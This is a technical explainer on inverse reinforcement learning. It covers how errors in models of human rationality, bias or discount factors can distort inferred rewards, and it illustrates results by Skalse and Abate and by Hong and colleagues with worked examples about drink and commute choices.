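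A related theorem covers models that can produce every policy in which each action has a positive probability. In the drinks example, these policies fill a triangle. If rewards that order policies the same way count as equivalent, the distinct rewards form only a circle and a single point for indifference. No continuous model can match these one-to-one with all the points of the triangle. So a continuous model that covers the triangle must give either different predictions for some equivalent rewards or the same prediction for some rewards that aren't equivalent. In the second case, the policy order can't always be inferred from behavior, even when the model is correct.

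### Habit, myopia, risk aversion and mistakes

Skalse and Abate leave models of risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting to future work, but their condition for the optimal policies is easy to apply to particular biases. Applying it means checking whether the best action is still the one taken most often.

A habit can be modeled as a fixed bonus for the usual choice. If Ines usually drinks tea and the bonus is 0.5, she takes coffee, tea and juice 57, 35 and 8% of the time, and the observer still identifies coffee as her favorite. If the bonus is 1.5, the rates are 36, 59 and 5%, and the observer wrongly infers that her favorite is tea. The observer identifies her favorite correctly as long as the bonus is smaller than the difference in worth between coffee and tea.

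Myopia has a similar threshold. On Ines's commute, cycling up the hill immediately lowers her reward by 0.8, but cycling also raises her chance of breakfast, which adds 1.8 in expected future reward. If she gives all future rewards half their proper weight, she still values cycling 0.1 more than the bus and cycles slightly more often than not. If she gives them 40% of their proper weight, she values the bus more, and the observer infers the wrong optimal policy.

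A risk-averse person can most often choose a safe option with a lower average value. Suppose the canteen adds a surprise dish that is worth 15 to Ines half the time and −2 otherwise, for an average of 6.5, while soup is worth 6. If she counts losses double, she treats the surprise as worth 5.5 and usually takes the soup, so the observer ranks soup higher. This ranking is wrong if a bad lunch is really worth −2 to her. If it really is as bad as −4, that number belongs in her reward function and the observer is right to rank soup higher.

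Mistakes cause no trouble if they are scattered. Ines only needs to get the best option more often than each alternative, even if that is less than half the time. If the button for juice is next to the one for coffee, she might get coffee 50% of the time, juice 40% and the third option 10%, and coffee would still be the most frequent. A consistent mistake is more dangerous. When Ines believed that the bus was never late, she took it on 69% of mornings, although the bicycle was better.

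These examples concern one person with one reward, but a model tolerates a bias only if the condition holds for every reward. With a habit worth 0.5, the condition fails for anyone whose two favorite drinks differ by less than 0.5. With the future given half its weight, it fails if breakfast is worth 8 instead of 10. Strictly speaking, then, the Boltzmann model tolerates neither bias. The model does tolerate slips whose frequency doesn't depend on the reward. If Ines always aims for the best drink but one press in three lands on one of the other two at random, she still gets the best drink most often, whatever the drinks are worth.

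### Impossible behavior and restricted rewards

The requirement that f can explain everything the person does excludes some people for whom the Boltzmann model seems to work well. If Ines never drinks juice, no finite reward explains her behavior, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to treat her as if she rarely drank it, and think the requirement could then be dropped. The result about optimal policies would then extend to people who never take some actions, including those who behave perfectly optimally.

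This reply is convincing for the optimal policies but not for the policy order. If an algorithm treats "never" as 0.1% instead of 1%, it infers a value for juice that is 2.3 lower relative to the other drinks. The ranking of any policy that includes juice can depend on this arbitrary choice.

Skalse and Abate prove that knowing something about the reward in advance does little to make the models more tolerant. If f tolerates g for all rewards, it also tolerates g on any subset of them, unless f and g are identical there. Conversely, suppose f determines the equivalence class of every reward when it is correct. If f tolerates g on a subset, then g agrees on that subset with some process that f tolerates for all rewards. For the policy order, for example, the person must still be Boltzmann-rational with some β for each reward in the subset, but need not be for rewards outside it.

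A minimum difference in reward between the best option and the next helps with biases of a fixed size. If Ines's favorite drink is always worth at least 1 more than the next, a habit worth 0.5 never changes which drink she takes most often. However, the observer should not require the same minimum difference in the rewards it infers. If the habit favors the second drink, a true difference of 1 would look like 0.5, and no reward the observer allows would fit.

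A preference for simple rewards doesn't change which errors a model tolerates. When f works correctly, all the rewards it could infer from a given behavior are equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks. Restricting the possible rewards cannot completely fix the optimality model either. If Ines likes exactly one drink and is indifferent between the others, her optimal choice reveals the whole policy order, but no harmless change to her reward alters the behavior the model predicts, so the model still tolerates no error. Restrictions can help more when the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, errors that none of the three standard models tolerates in general.

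### Allowing a small error

A model can fail the all-or-nothing standard even when the inferred reward is safe to optimize. If coffee and tea are equally good, the condition for the Boltzmann model requires Ines to choose them exactly equally often. If she chooses coffee 45% of the time, tea 40% and juice 15%, the observer infers that only coffee is best. The true and inferred rewards then have different optimal policies, so the model fails, but an assistant that always serves coffee still does as well as possible under the true reward. In their follow-up paper, Skalse and Abate call their earlier standard "somewhat blunt" because it cannot distinguish small errors from large ones.

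The graded version replaces equivalence with distance. A model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. When f is correct, any two rewards for which it predicts the same behavior must also be within ε of each other. The other two conditions stay the same. With STARC as the distance and ε = 0, this definition reduces to the policy-order standard.

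For the two noisy models, the lemma carries over almost unchanged. Such a model is ε-robust to g exactly when g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that moves each reward by a distance of at most ε. For ε below 0.5, Skalse and Abate describe all such t. Any change that preserves the policy order is free. In between such changes, t can shift the reward by a Euclidean distance of up to

sin(2 arcsin ε) × the length of the shortest equivalent reward,

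which is about 2ε times that length when ε is small.

In the drinks example, take ε = 0.1 and suppose the observer correctly infers that coffee is worth 3 and juice 1. Its estimate for tea can then fall anywhere between about 1.65 and 2.35 and stay within the limit. This means Ines can take tea on 19 to 32% of afternoons, instead of the predicted 24.5%, provided she still takes coffee 7.4 times as often as juice. The rates of 50/30/20%, which failed the policy-order standard, are also well within the limit.

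The graded version can disagree with the standard based on optimal policies. Rates of 50/10/40% give a distance of 0.66, but an assistant that serves the inferred favorite loses nothing. Rates of 40/50/10% give a distance of only 0.32, but the same assistant loses half of what is at stake. Because the distance reflects the worst switch between policies, it can misrank errors for someone who needs only the best policy.

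Allowing for error also means that a wrong model can have a smaller worst-case error than the correct one. Suppose a person would behave identically under two rewards that are 2ε apart. An observer with the correct model may pick the wrong one and be off by 2ε, while an observer with a suitable wrong model may always infer a reward halfway between them and never be off by more than ε. Skalse and Abate call this advantage, which is impossible under the all-or-nothing standard, somewhat pathological. They show that it is limited, because if f is ε-robust to g, rewards that produce the same behavior under g are at most 2ε apart.

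The graded version helps the optimality model little. When the allowed distance between rewards is below some threshold, the model is still not robust to any misspecification, because rewards with the same optimal policies can be far apart. For example, if coffee is the favorite of three drinks, tea could be almost as good and juice much worse, or the other way round. With three drinks, the threshold is about 0.87, close to the maximum distance of 1.

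The characterization is complete for the noisy models, but Skalse and Abate concede that it is hard to interpret. It limits how far the altered reward can be from the true one, but researchers can measure only how far a model's predictions are from the person's behavior.

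## How much a small error in predicted behavior can distort the reward

Two analyses seem to disagree about whether the inferred reward must be almost right when every probability a behavioral model gives is within a fraction of a percentage point of the truth. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard noisy models do not guarantee this, however accurate their predictions are. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that under certain assumptions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward.

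### When similar behavior implies similar rewards

Let f be the observer's model and g the process that really produces the behavior. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if g differs from f but the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart for every reward R. The distance between policies can be the Euclidean distance between their action probabilities. The model f is ε-robust to δ-perturbation if the inferred reward is within ε of the true one for every such g that produces only policies f can also produce. δ-perturbations cover any bias that has little effect on behavior, as well as sampling error, because an observer with limited data sees only an approximation of the person's policy.

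A model f has this property exactly when it is separating, which means any two rewards more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. To see why separation is sufficient, suppose a person with reward R behaves within δ of f(R), and that this behavior is what f predicts for some other reward R′. Then f(R) and f(R′) are within δ of each other, so R and R′ are at most ε apart.

If f is not separating, there are two rewards more than ε apart whose predicted policies are within δ of each other. A person could follow the model for every reward except the first, for which they behave as the model predicts for the second. They never deviate from the model by more than δ, but if they have the first reward, the observer can infer the second.

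Separation is easy to confuse with continuity, but it requires the reverse, that similar predictions come only from similar rewards.

### A person who barely prefers coffee

Skalse and Abate prove that very different rewards can produce nearly identical behavior under any continuous behavioral model. They measure the difference between rewards with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. For every ε below 1 and every positive δ, there are two rewards more than ε apart for which the model predicts policies at most δ apart. This result applies to both standard noisy models, since both are continuous.

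Suppose Ines can choose only between coffee and tea, and coffee is worth 0.004 more to her. With β = 1, the observer's model predicts that she takes coffee on 50.1% of afternoons, but a slight bias toward tea lowers the actual rate to 49.9%. The prediction is wrong by only 0.2 percentage points, yet the observer infers that tea is worth 0.004 more than coffee. The inferred preference is the reverse of her true one, so the STARC distance is 1. Chance could cause the same reversal without any bias, since it takes about a million afternoons to reliably tell a rate of 50.1% from an even split.

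The same construction works for any reward R that values some policies above others. For any positive number k, the rewards kR and −kR rank policies in opposite order, so the distance between them is always 1. As k shrinks, both approach the reward that is zero everywhere, and a continuous model's predictions for both approach its prediction for that zero reward. For any δ > 0, a small enough k therefore brings the two predictions within δ of each other.

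The mistake hardly matters in Ines's case, because an assistant that always brings her tea lowers her reward by only 0.004 per afternoon. STARC still gives the maximum distance because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and here the loss equals the whole gap.

A nearly even choice can still have high stakes. Someone with a β of 0.001 choosing between options whose rewards differ by 4 also takes the better option 50.1% of the time. A person choosing between two pension plans without understanding either might behave like this, and could lose a lot if an assistant chose the wrong plan for them.

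### Restricting the size of the reward

Skalse and Abate accept that rewards so close to zero are unlikely to be people's real preferences or the output of a learning algorithm. They say this theorem is their only negative result whose counterexamples could be ruled out by suitable assumptions about the true reward. But they prove that one natural assumption, that all reward functions have the same Euclidean length, does not help.

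The reason is that a reward can be large without affecting any decision. Suppose coffee is worth 7.002 to Ines and tea 6.998. Swapping the two numbers gives a reward of the same length, almost 10. The drinks differ by only 0.004 in both cases, so the model predicts that she chooses coffee 50.1% of the time under the first reward and 49.9% under the second. In a longer decision problem, potential shaping can also make a reward larger without changing any decision. Requiring a minimum length doesn't help, because the 7s can be replaced with arbitrarily large numbers.

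A better restriction would set a minimum size for the part of the reward that affects policies, which is the shortest equivalent reward used in STARC. The theorem would no longer apply, because it covers sets that contain all rewards of some fixed length, and this restriction removes some of them. For example, if the two drinks must differ in reward by at least 1, Ines takes her favorite at least 73% of the time. Her behavior would have to change by at least 46 percentage points to match a permitted reward with the opposite preference.

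However, a minimum alone does not make the noisy models separating. Suppose coffee, tea and juice are worth 20, 10 and 0 to Ines. With β = 1, she takes coffee more than 99.99% of the time. If tea and juice swap values, every predicted probability changes by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.5. The observer would have to learn how she ranks tea and juice from the few choices in 100,000 when she does not take coffee.

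With both a minimum and a maximum, the two noisy models are separating. Once shaping and redistribution are removed, the permitted rewards form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set has a smallest value. The distance between predicted policies therefore has a smallest value among all pairs of permitted rewards at least ε apart. That value is above zero because these models make identical predictions only for rewards with the same policy order, so any δ below it works.

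This restores the guarantee for people who are neither almost indifferent nor almost perfectly consistent, relative to the noise the observer assumes. The tolerable δ may still be tiny, and the guarantee holds only if the limits are correct.

### A quirk that coincides with the data

Hong and colleagues instead describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the worth of each drink. The observer sees a set of states and actions and chooses the parameters that make these actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure the error in the reward as the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true parameters.

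They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In each state, this is

KL = Σ π(a | s) · log(π(a | s) / π̃(a | s)), with the sum over all actions a,

where π is the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one. It is zero if the predictions are exact and infinite if the person sometimes does something the model rules out. The worst-case version takes the largest divergence over all states and all possible rewards. The average version uses only the true reward and averages over the states the person visits.

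One negative result concerns continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any dataset, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person whose worst-case divergence from the model is arbitrarily small, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. Every observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample.

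A small error in predicted behavior can greatly distort the inferred reward if it occurs at exactly the observed actions. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the scale they prefer. The observer sees a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a low θ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, they pick a number in it less than once in a million choices, so the model's predictions are almost perfect overall, even though the one observed choice fell in the interval.

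The general proof does the same around every action in the dataset. According to the theorem, the squared error can exceed half the largest possible squared distance between parameters. This constant is slightly too high. If the inferred parameter is in the middle of its range, the true one is at most half the range away, so the squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. The conclusion that the error can be very large still holds.

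Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the data and the data have to be unrepresentative of what the person usually does. In the example, more data would expose the problem, since almost none of thousands of independent choices would fall in the strange interval, and the observer would infer a θ near 0. The nearly indifferent coffee drinker's actions, however, are ordinary and discrete, and the observer would infer the wrong preference even from unlimited data.

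### A bound on the average error

The positive result requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Consider the logarithm of an action's probability as a function of the reward parameters. Strong log-concavity means that this function curves downward everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with some fixed curvature c > 0. Under this assumption, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence.

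With unlimited data, a short argument gives the same bound. Let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃ over the person's choices when the assumed model has parameters θ. The observer picks the θ̃ that minimizes L. Because of the curvature, L rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̃, so L(θ*) − L(θ̃) is at least c/2 times the squared error, where θ* is the true parameter vector. L also has a floor, because the person's choices are partly random. L(θ*) exceeds this floor by exactly the average KL divergence, so it exceeds L(θ̃) by at most that amount. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence.

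Hong and colleagues assume log-concavity for both the person and the model, but this argument needs it only for the model. That makes the assumption easier to check, since the observer knows the model's formula.

For a single choice between coffee and tea, let θ be how much more coffee is worth than tea. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing coffee. If θ lies between −1 and 1, the curvature is at least c = 0.197, so 2/c is about 10. Suppose the true θ is 1, so the model predicts that Ines chooses coffee 73.1% of the time, but she chooses it only 70% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.0024, and the bound limits the error in θ to 0.156. The observer infers a θ of 0.847, so the actual error is 0.153.

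The bound weakens when preferences can be strong, because someone who almost always takes coffee reveals little about how much they prefer it. If θ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, c is only 0.0066, and the same divergence allows an error of 0.85.

Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, an action that has become less attractive as a reward parameter rises must not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. They give a counterexample in a nine-cell grid, where the value of moving up from the center is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Such reversals can occur whenever one action leads to two different goals.

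### Wrong beliefs and shortsightedness

Hong and colleagues apply the bound to two biases. In both cases the person follows the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, but with a wrong parameter. If the person is wrong about the dynamics,

average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and Δ is the largest total difference between believed and assumed outcome probabilities for any action. If the person has a discount factor γ* and the observer assumes γ̃,

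average KL ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

Multiplying either bound by 2/c gives a bound on the squared error in the reward. Skalse and Abate found that the standard models tolerate no error in the discount factor γ. The discounting result is consistent with their finding because it rests on an assumption that rules out the ambiguity behind it.

These limits shrink to zero with the bias, but they can be far larger than the actual divergence. When Ines wrongly believes that the bus is never late, Δ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. With two actions, rewards up to 10 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 1,600. The actual divergence between the observer's prediction (73% cycling) and Ines's behavior (31%) is 0.38.

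The main bound is much tighter when computed from the actual divergence. Suppose breakfast can be worth anything from 0 to 10. Cycling makes breakfast only slightly more likely, so the observer can learn little about its worth from the commute, and c is 0.0064. The bound limits the error to about 11, and the observer's actual error is 10. A wrong belief about one bus ruins the inference here, but it also causes a large, visible error in predicted behavior.

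### Tests in grids and a landing game

Hong and colleagues tested whether inferred rewards become more accurate as models of human behavior improve. Their first tests used three grid environments of 8 by 4 cells, with walls, lava, a goal and a less valuable stopping point on the way. The observer had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction.

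Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance, so they headed for the goal even when the stopping point was safer. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the stopping point. In both cases, the error in the inferred worth grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally. The size of the bias predicted this error less well than the divergence did. In one grid, underestimating the chance of slipping by the same amount distorted the reward more than in the other grids, but it also changed behavior more.

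These results support the general pattern, but they hardly test the formulas. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit for wrong dynamics is 75,000 times Δ, so almost any outcome would satisfy it.

The next tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which the observer inferred from 10,000 observed actions by choosing among 32 candidates. The team used 10 independent datasets for each setting. One group of simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft and often failed to move far enough sideways. Another group was still learning the game, and the team simulated this by stopping a policy's training early. When the divergence was small, the error in the inferred position was again small.

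Finally, the team collected games from 10 people playing a simplified version with discrete actions. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled data and treated it as the true human policy. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. The observer's model was a mixture of this human policy and a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, the divergence and the error in the inferred position both fell, and no small error in the model led to a large error in the inference.

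This result is encouraging, but the test is narrow. The mixture becomes the true model at one end, so the error had to become small there. A realistic attempt to improve a human model might fix one bias while leaving another, and it need not follow the same path. The demonstrator was also an average of 10 people, and the observer had to infer only one number, which avoids most of the ambiguity that makes a full reward function hard to infer.

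### Why both results can be true

The two analyses differ in almost every premise.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues, positive result |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | any reward, including the least favorable | one fixed reward |
| Error in the model | the least favorable error of size δ | the actual error, averaged over visited states |
| Distance between rewards | STARC, which ignores scale | squared Euclidean distance between parameters |
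| Unique reward | not assumed | assumed |
| Condition on the model | continuity | strong log-concavity |
| Data | the whole policy | a dataset, with the error averaged over datasets |

Both results apply to the coffee drinker who should choose coffee 50.1% of the time and chooses it 49.9% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.000008. If θ lies between −1 and 1, the positive result limits the error in θ to 0.009. The actual error is 0.008, less than half a percent of the range. But θ has changed from 0.004 to −0.004, so the inferred preference is reversed and the STARC distance is 1. The reward is unique in this example, so the two results differ only in how they measure the error.

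The worst case is rare if people's values of θ are spread evenly between −1 and 1. An error of 0.2 percentage points can then make the observer wrong about which drink a person prefers only if that person's θ is within 0.008 of zero. Fewer than one person in a hundred is that close to zero.

Hong and colleagues point out a similar contrast in results in Bayesian statistics, where the observer infers a probability distribution instead of a single best estimate. Owhadi and colleagues showed in 2015 that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, while Sprungk showed in 2020 that inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently.

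Hong and colleagues compared reward parameters by Euclidean distance, despite its weaknesses, because people often want to use an inferred reward in a new environment. In some environments, a small difference between rewards can cause a large loss, and they could not bound that loss without knowing the new environment.

### The disputed assumptions

Skalse and Abate object that the reward is not unique in most real cases. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness is a strong assumption, but treat it as a separate problem from misspecification. The two problems are hard to separate because log-concavity already implies uniqueness. If potential shaping can change the parameters without changing behavior, the action probabilities are constant in that direction, and no positive c exists. The bound therefore cannot apply to an unrestricted reward function, and needs a small set of parameters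 for which different values produce different behavior.

Skalse and Abate also call strong log-concavity a "rather opaque condition" and say nobody has shown whether it usually holds. This criticism is fair for problems with many steps, where even a nine-cell grid can violate the condition, but less so for single choices under Boltzmann rationality with rewards linear in the parameters, where one can calculate c directly. Hong and colleagues suspect that weaker assumptions would be enough. They also warn that someone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

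Later work replaces some of these assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the reward unique by adding an explicit rule, for example that doing nothing has zero reward in every state. For the maximal causal entropy model, the error in the reward is then at most a constant times the error in the log-probabilities of actions, plus an error from estimating long-run values. The bound holds without log-concavity, but the constant is larger when γ is closer to 1 or when the data rarely cover the actions that the rule refers to.

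The rule can be based on data instead of a guess. In a simulation with 20 actions, the same work used a second dataset of outcomes to estimate the average reward in each state. With 5,000 additional trajectories, the mean squared error in the reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when the method relied only on the assumption that one action had zero reward.

The bound is meant for errors in estimating the policy from data, but the formula that turns a policy into a reward is the same whatever caused the error. The bound therefore also limits how much a slightly wrong behavioral model can distort the reward, provided the true reward satisfies the rule. If it doesn't, the method still returns a unique reward, but not the person's true one.

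Because the bound depends on logarithms, it is weakest when behavior is nearly deterministic. If the observer sees Ines take coffee 49.9% of the time instead of 50%, the inferred reward difference between coffee and tea changes by 0.004. If the observer sees 99.8% instead of 99.9%, it changes by 0.69.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes that a mistaken demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's slightly wrong reward would, apart from the usual error due to limited data. Assuming that the error in the reward is small avoids the problem of the nearly indifferent person. This assumption suits someone who is slightly wrong about the goal of a task. If a bias is known only from its small effect on behavior, one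 would first have to show that a nearby reward explains the behavior.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the negative result for continuous actions and avoids choosing a behavioral model in advance. It trains a system to predict rewards directly from behavior, including behavior that is far from optimal.

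## Errors in the discount factor, and people whose preferences change over time

An observer who infers a reward from behavior has to assume a discount factor γ, and the right value is hard to determine. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. They prove that the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be close to the true one, however small the error in γ. Their theorem applies to every behavioral model whose predictions stay the same under potential shaping, including all three standard models.

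### A detour along the river

After work, Ines can go straight home, which is worth 0.8 to her. She can also walk to the river first, which is worth 0, and then home along the water, which is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she slightly prefers it.

Potential shaping moves reward between the two legs of the detour. If the potential is x = 20 at the river and 0 everywhere else, then at γ = 0.9 the walk to the river gains 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the walk home loses 20. The rewards for the two legs change from 0 and 1 to 18 and −19, which could describe a woman who loves the river but dreads the walk home.

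| Rewards of the detour | Straight home | Detour at γ = 0.9 | Detour at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 18, then −19 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

If both women discount by 0.9, they behave identically, so an observer cannot tell their rewards apart. At a discount factor of 0.91, the first should take the detour and the second should go straight home. Since there is only one decision, the two rewards rank policies in opposite order at 0.91, and their STARC distance is 1.

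Skalse and Abate use a three-state environment like this one to explain their theorem. Suppose the person discounts by γ₂, the observer assumes a different factor γ₁, and the true and inferred rewards are compared at a common factor γ₃. The inferred reward may then have the wrong optimal policies, and no bound below 0.5 on its STARC distance from the true reward can be guaranteed. A bound of 0.5 would be of little use, since even a reward that values all policies equally would meet it.

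The proof uses the fact that γ₃ cannot equal both γ₁ and γ₂. If γ₃ differs from the person's factor, some pairs of rewards lead the person to behave identically but are almost opposite at γ₃, so no inferred reward can be close to both. If γ₃ differs from the observer's factor, the same kind of pair exists among the rewards that fit the observed behavior, and the observer may pick the wrong one.

The theorem covers every environment except those in which actions have no effect on the next state, such as the canteen. In these environments, nobody has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, so γ doesn't affect which policies are best.

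A small error in γ does harm only if the rewards are large enough for the error to reverse the choice. At γ = 0.91, each unit of x lowers the value of the detour by 0.01, so x has to exceed 11. If the two discount factors differed by only 0.001, x would have to exceed 101. If no reward could be larger than 10 in size, x could be at most 11, which at 0.91 would make the detour worth exactly as much as going straight home. The harmful cases are therefore those in which large rewards almost cancel. Such cases are plausible, since a long night of drinking and the morning after it could have this form.

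### The discount factor used for planning

Whether the harm occurs depends on which discount factor a planner later uses with the inferred reward. Under Boltzmann rationality, the observer can infer from the log-odds of Ines's choices how much her options differ in long-run value, whatever γ the observer assumes. The observer needs γ only to divide those values into rewards for single steps. If the planner uses the same γ, these rewards add up to the right values, and the resulting plan is the one Ines considers best.

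Suppose Ines discounts by 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. Rewards of −18.2 and then 20.99 for the detour fit her behavior, because −18.2 + 0.91 × 20.99 is 0.9. A planner that uses 0.91 correctly recommends the detour. If someone then discovers Ines's real discount factor and plans with 0.9, without inferring the reward again, the detour is worth only 0.69 and the planner wrongly recommends going straight home.

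Inferring a reward with the correct discount factor γ doesn't help if the planner later uses a different one. Skalse and Abate prove that among the rewards consistent with a person's behavior at one discount factor, some are arbitrarily close to being opposites at any other discount factor. This is a problem for an assistant that is meant to be more patient than the person it learns from.

### Assuming a short horizon on purpose

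When data are scarce, an observer may do better with a discount factor lower than the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward and discount factor together, plan with both, and evaluate the resulting behavior under the true reward and discount factor. Their result is compatible with the theorem because they never combine the inferred reward with a different discount factor.

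Their explanation is overfitting. An observer with few observations has to guess what the demonstrator would do in all the other states, and a far-sighted planner offers more ways to guess wrong. For an optimal demonstrator, they bound the loss in any state, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

2 R_max / (1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S| |Π| / δ) / 2N) + R_max (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

Here γ₀ is the true discount factor, γ̂ the assumed one, R_max the largest possible reward, N the number of observed choices, |S| the number of states, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term grows with γ̂ and shrinks with more data. The second term falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The best γ̂ can therefore be lower than γ₀.

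The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but little else. With γ₀ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 R_max, and assuming γ̂ = 0.9 makes the bound's second term 90 R_max. The claim that |Π| grows with γ̂ also needs a restriction that the definition omits. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy at γ̂ = 0, which is correct if all candidate rewards favor the same immediate action in each state. If the candidates can favor any action, every deterministic policy is optimal for some candidate even at γ̂ = 0.

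The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of simulated grid, with an optimal demonstrator whose discount factor was 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's. For both algorithms and every amount of data they tested, assuming a factor below 0.99 gave the fewest errors. With little data, errors typically fell at first as the assumed factor rose, then climbed sharply.

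They also tried choosing the factor by cross-validation, fitting the reward to 80% of the observations and testing 20 candidate factors on the rest. This worked almost as well as choosing the factor with knowledge of the demonstrator's action in every state. Someone who only wants to imitate the demonstrator can therefore pick whichever factor predicts best. But the factor that predicted best was too low in every task, so this is a poor way to find out how patient the demonstrator is.

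### When a small error in γ stays small

Hong and colleagues proved a bound for errors in γ that applies only when a single reward fits the behavior. Both detour rewards fit it, so the bound does not cover the pairs that Skalse and Abate's theorem relies on.

Suppose the observer knows that going straight home is worth 0.8 and the walk to the river is worth 0, and has to infer only y, the value of the walk along the water. With β = 1, Ines's choices show that the detour is better by 0.1. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.91 solves 0.91y − 0.8 = 0.1 and gets 0.989, while the true value is 1. If y can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, Hong and colleagues' main bound limits the error to 0.012, and the actual error is 0.011.

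Long delays magnify the error even with a single unknown. If the reward arrives after n steps, the observer misjudges its worth by a factor of (0.9/0.91)ⁿ. For a reward 50 steps away, the inferred worth is 0.58 instead of 1. Severe short-sightedness can also mislead an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person settles for a nearby reward without seeing a larger one farther away.

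Restricting the possible rewards can avoid Skalse and Abate's negative result only if no two of the remaining rewards could be confused because of shaping.

### Estimating the discount factor from choices

Economists need to know γ because their forecasts of behavior under new conditions depend on it. According to Abbring and Daljord, earlier work either assumed a value or relied on exclusion restrictions that are hard to interpret and to satisfy in practice. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some change leaves part of the person's decision problem unaffected. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that such a restriction can reveal γ, but they applied it to a quantity that combines immediate rewards with expected future ones.

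*Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) applies the restriction to the immediate rewards themselves. This requires something that changes a person's prospects but not their immediate reward. Each such restriction gives an equation in which γ is the only unknown.

A strike on Ines's bus line could provide one. Suppose the bus is late on 20% of ordinary mornings and 50% of strike mornings, and that the ride is equally pleasant on both. If Ines arrives early, she chooses between breakfast, worth 2 to her in this example, and her desk, which the observer assumes is worth 0. She chooses breakfast on 88% of the mornings when she arrives early. Under the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1, the observer can infer from this rate that being early is worth log(1 + e²), or about 2.127.

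Cycling raises her chance of being early by 0.2 on ordinary mornings and by 0.5 on strike mornings. The log-odds of cycling therefore differ between the two kinds of morning by 0.3 × γ × 2.127, since the terms for the hill and the bus ride cancel. If the observed difference is 0.574, γ is 0.9. Shaping cannot affect this calculation, because moving reward to or from an early arrival would change the value of the desk, which the observer has fixed.

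The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the ride. If strike buses are also more crowded, and the crowding lowers Ines's reward by just 0.05, the same calculation gives a γ of 0.98. Abbring and Daljord show that even under a correct restriction, several discount factors can solve the equation, though only finitely many. For example, if a change raises reward by 2 one step later and lowers it by 2 the step after, its effect on the log-odds is 2γ − 2γ². An observed effect of 0.32 then fits both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8.

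### Preferences that change as time passes

So far, Ines has discounted by the same factor at every step. Many behavioral studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the consequence with money. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person switches to the $100. Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting, which uses a constant factor per step, is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

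*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym as an example. Suppose Ines can buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. If she buys it, she can exercise, with a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, with a reward of 30. She can also go home without exercising after buying it.

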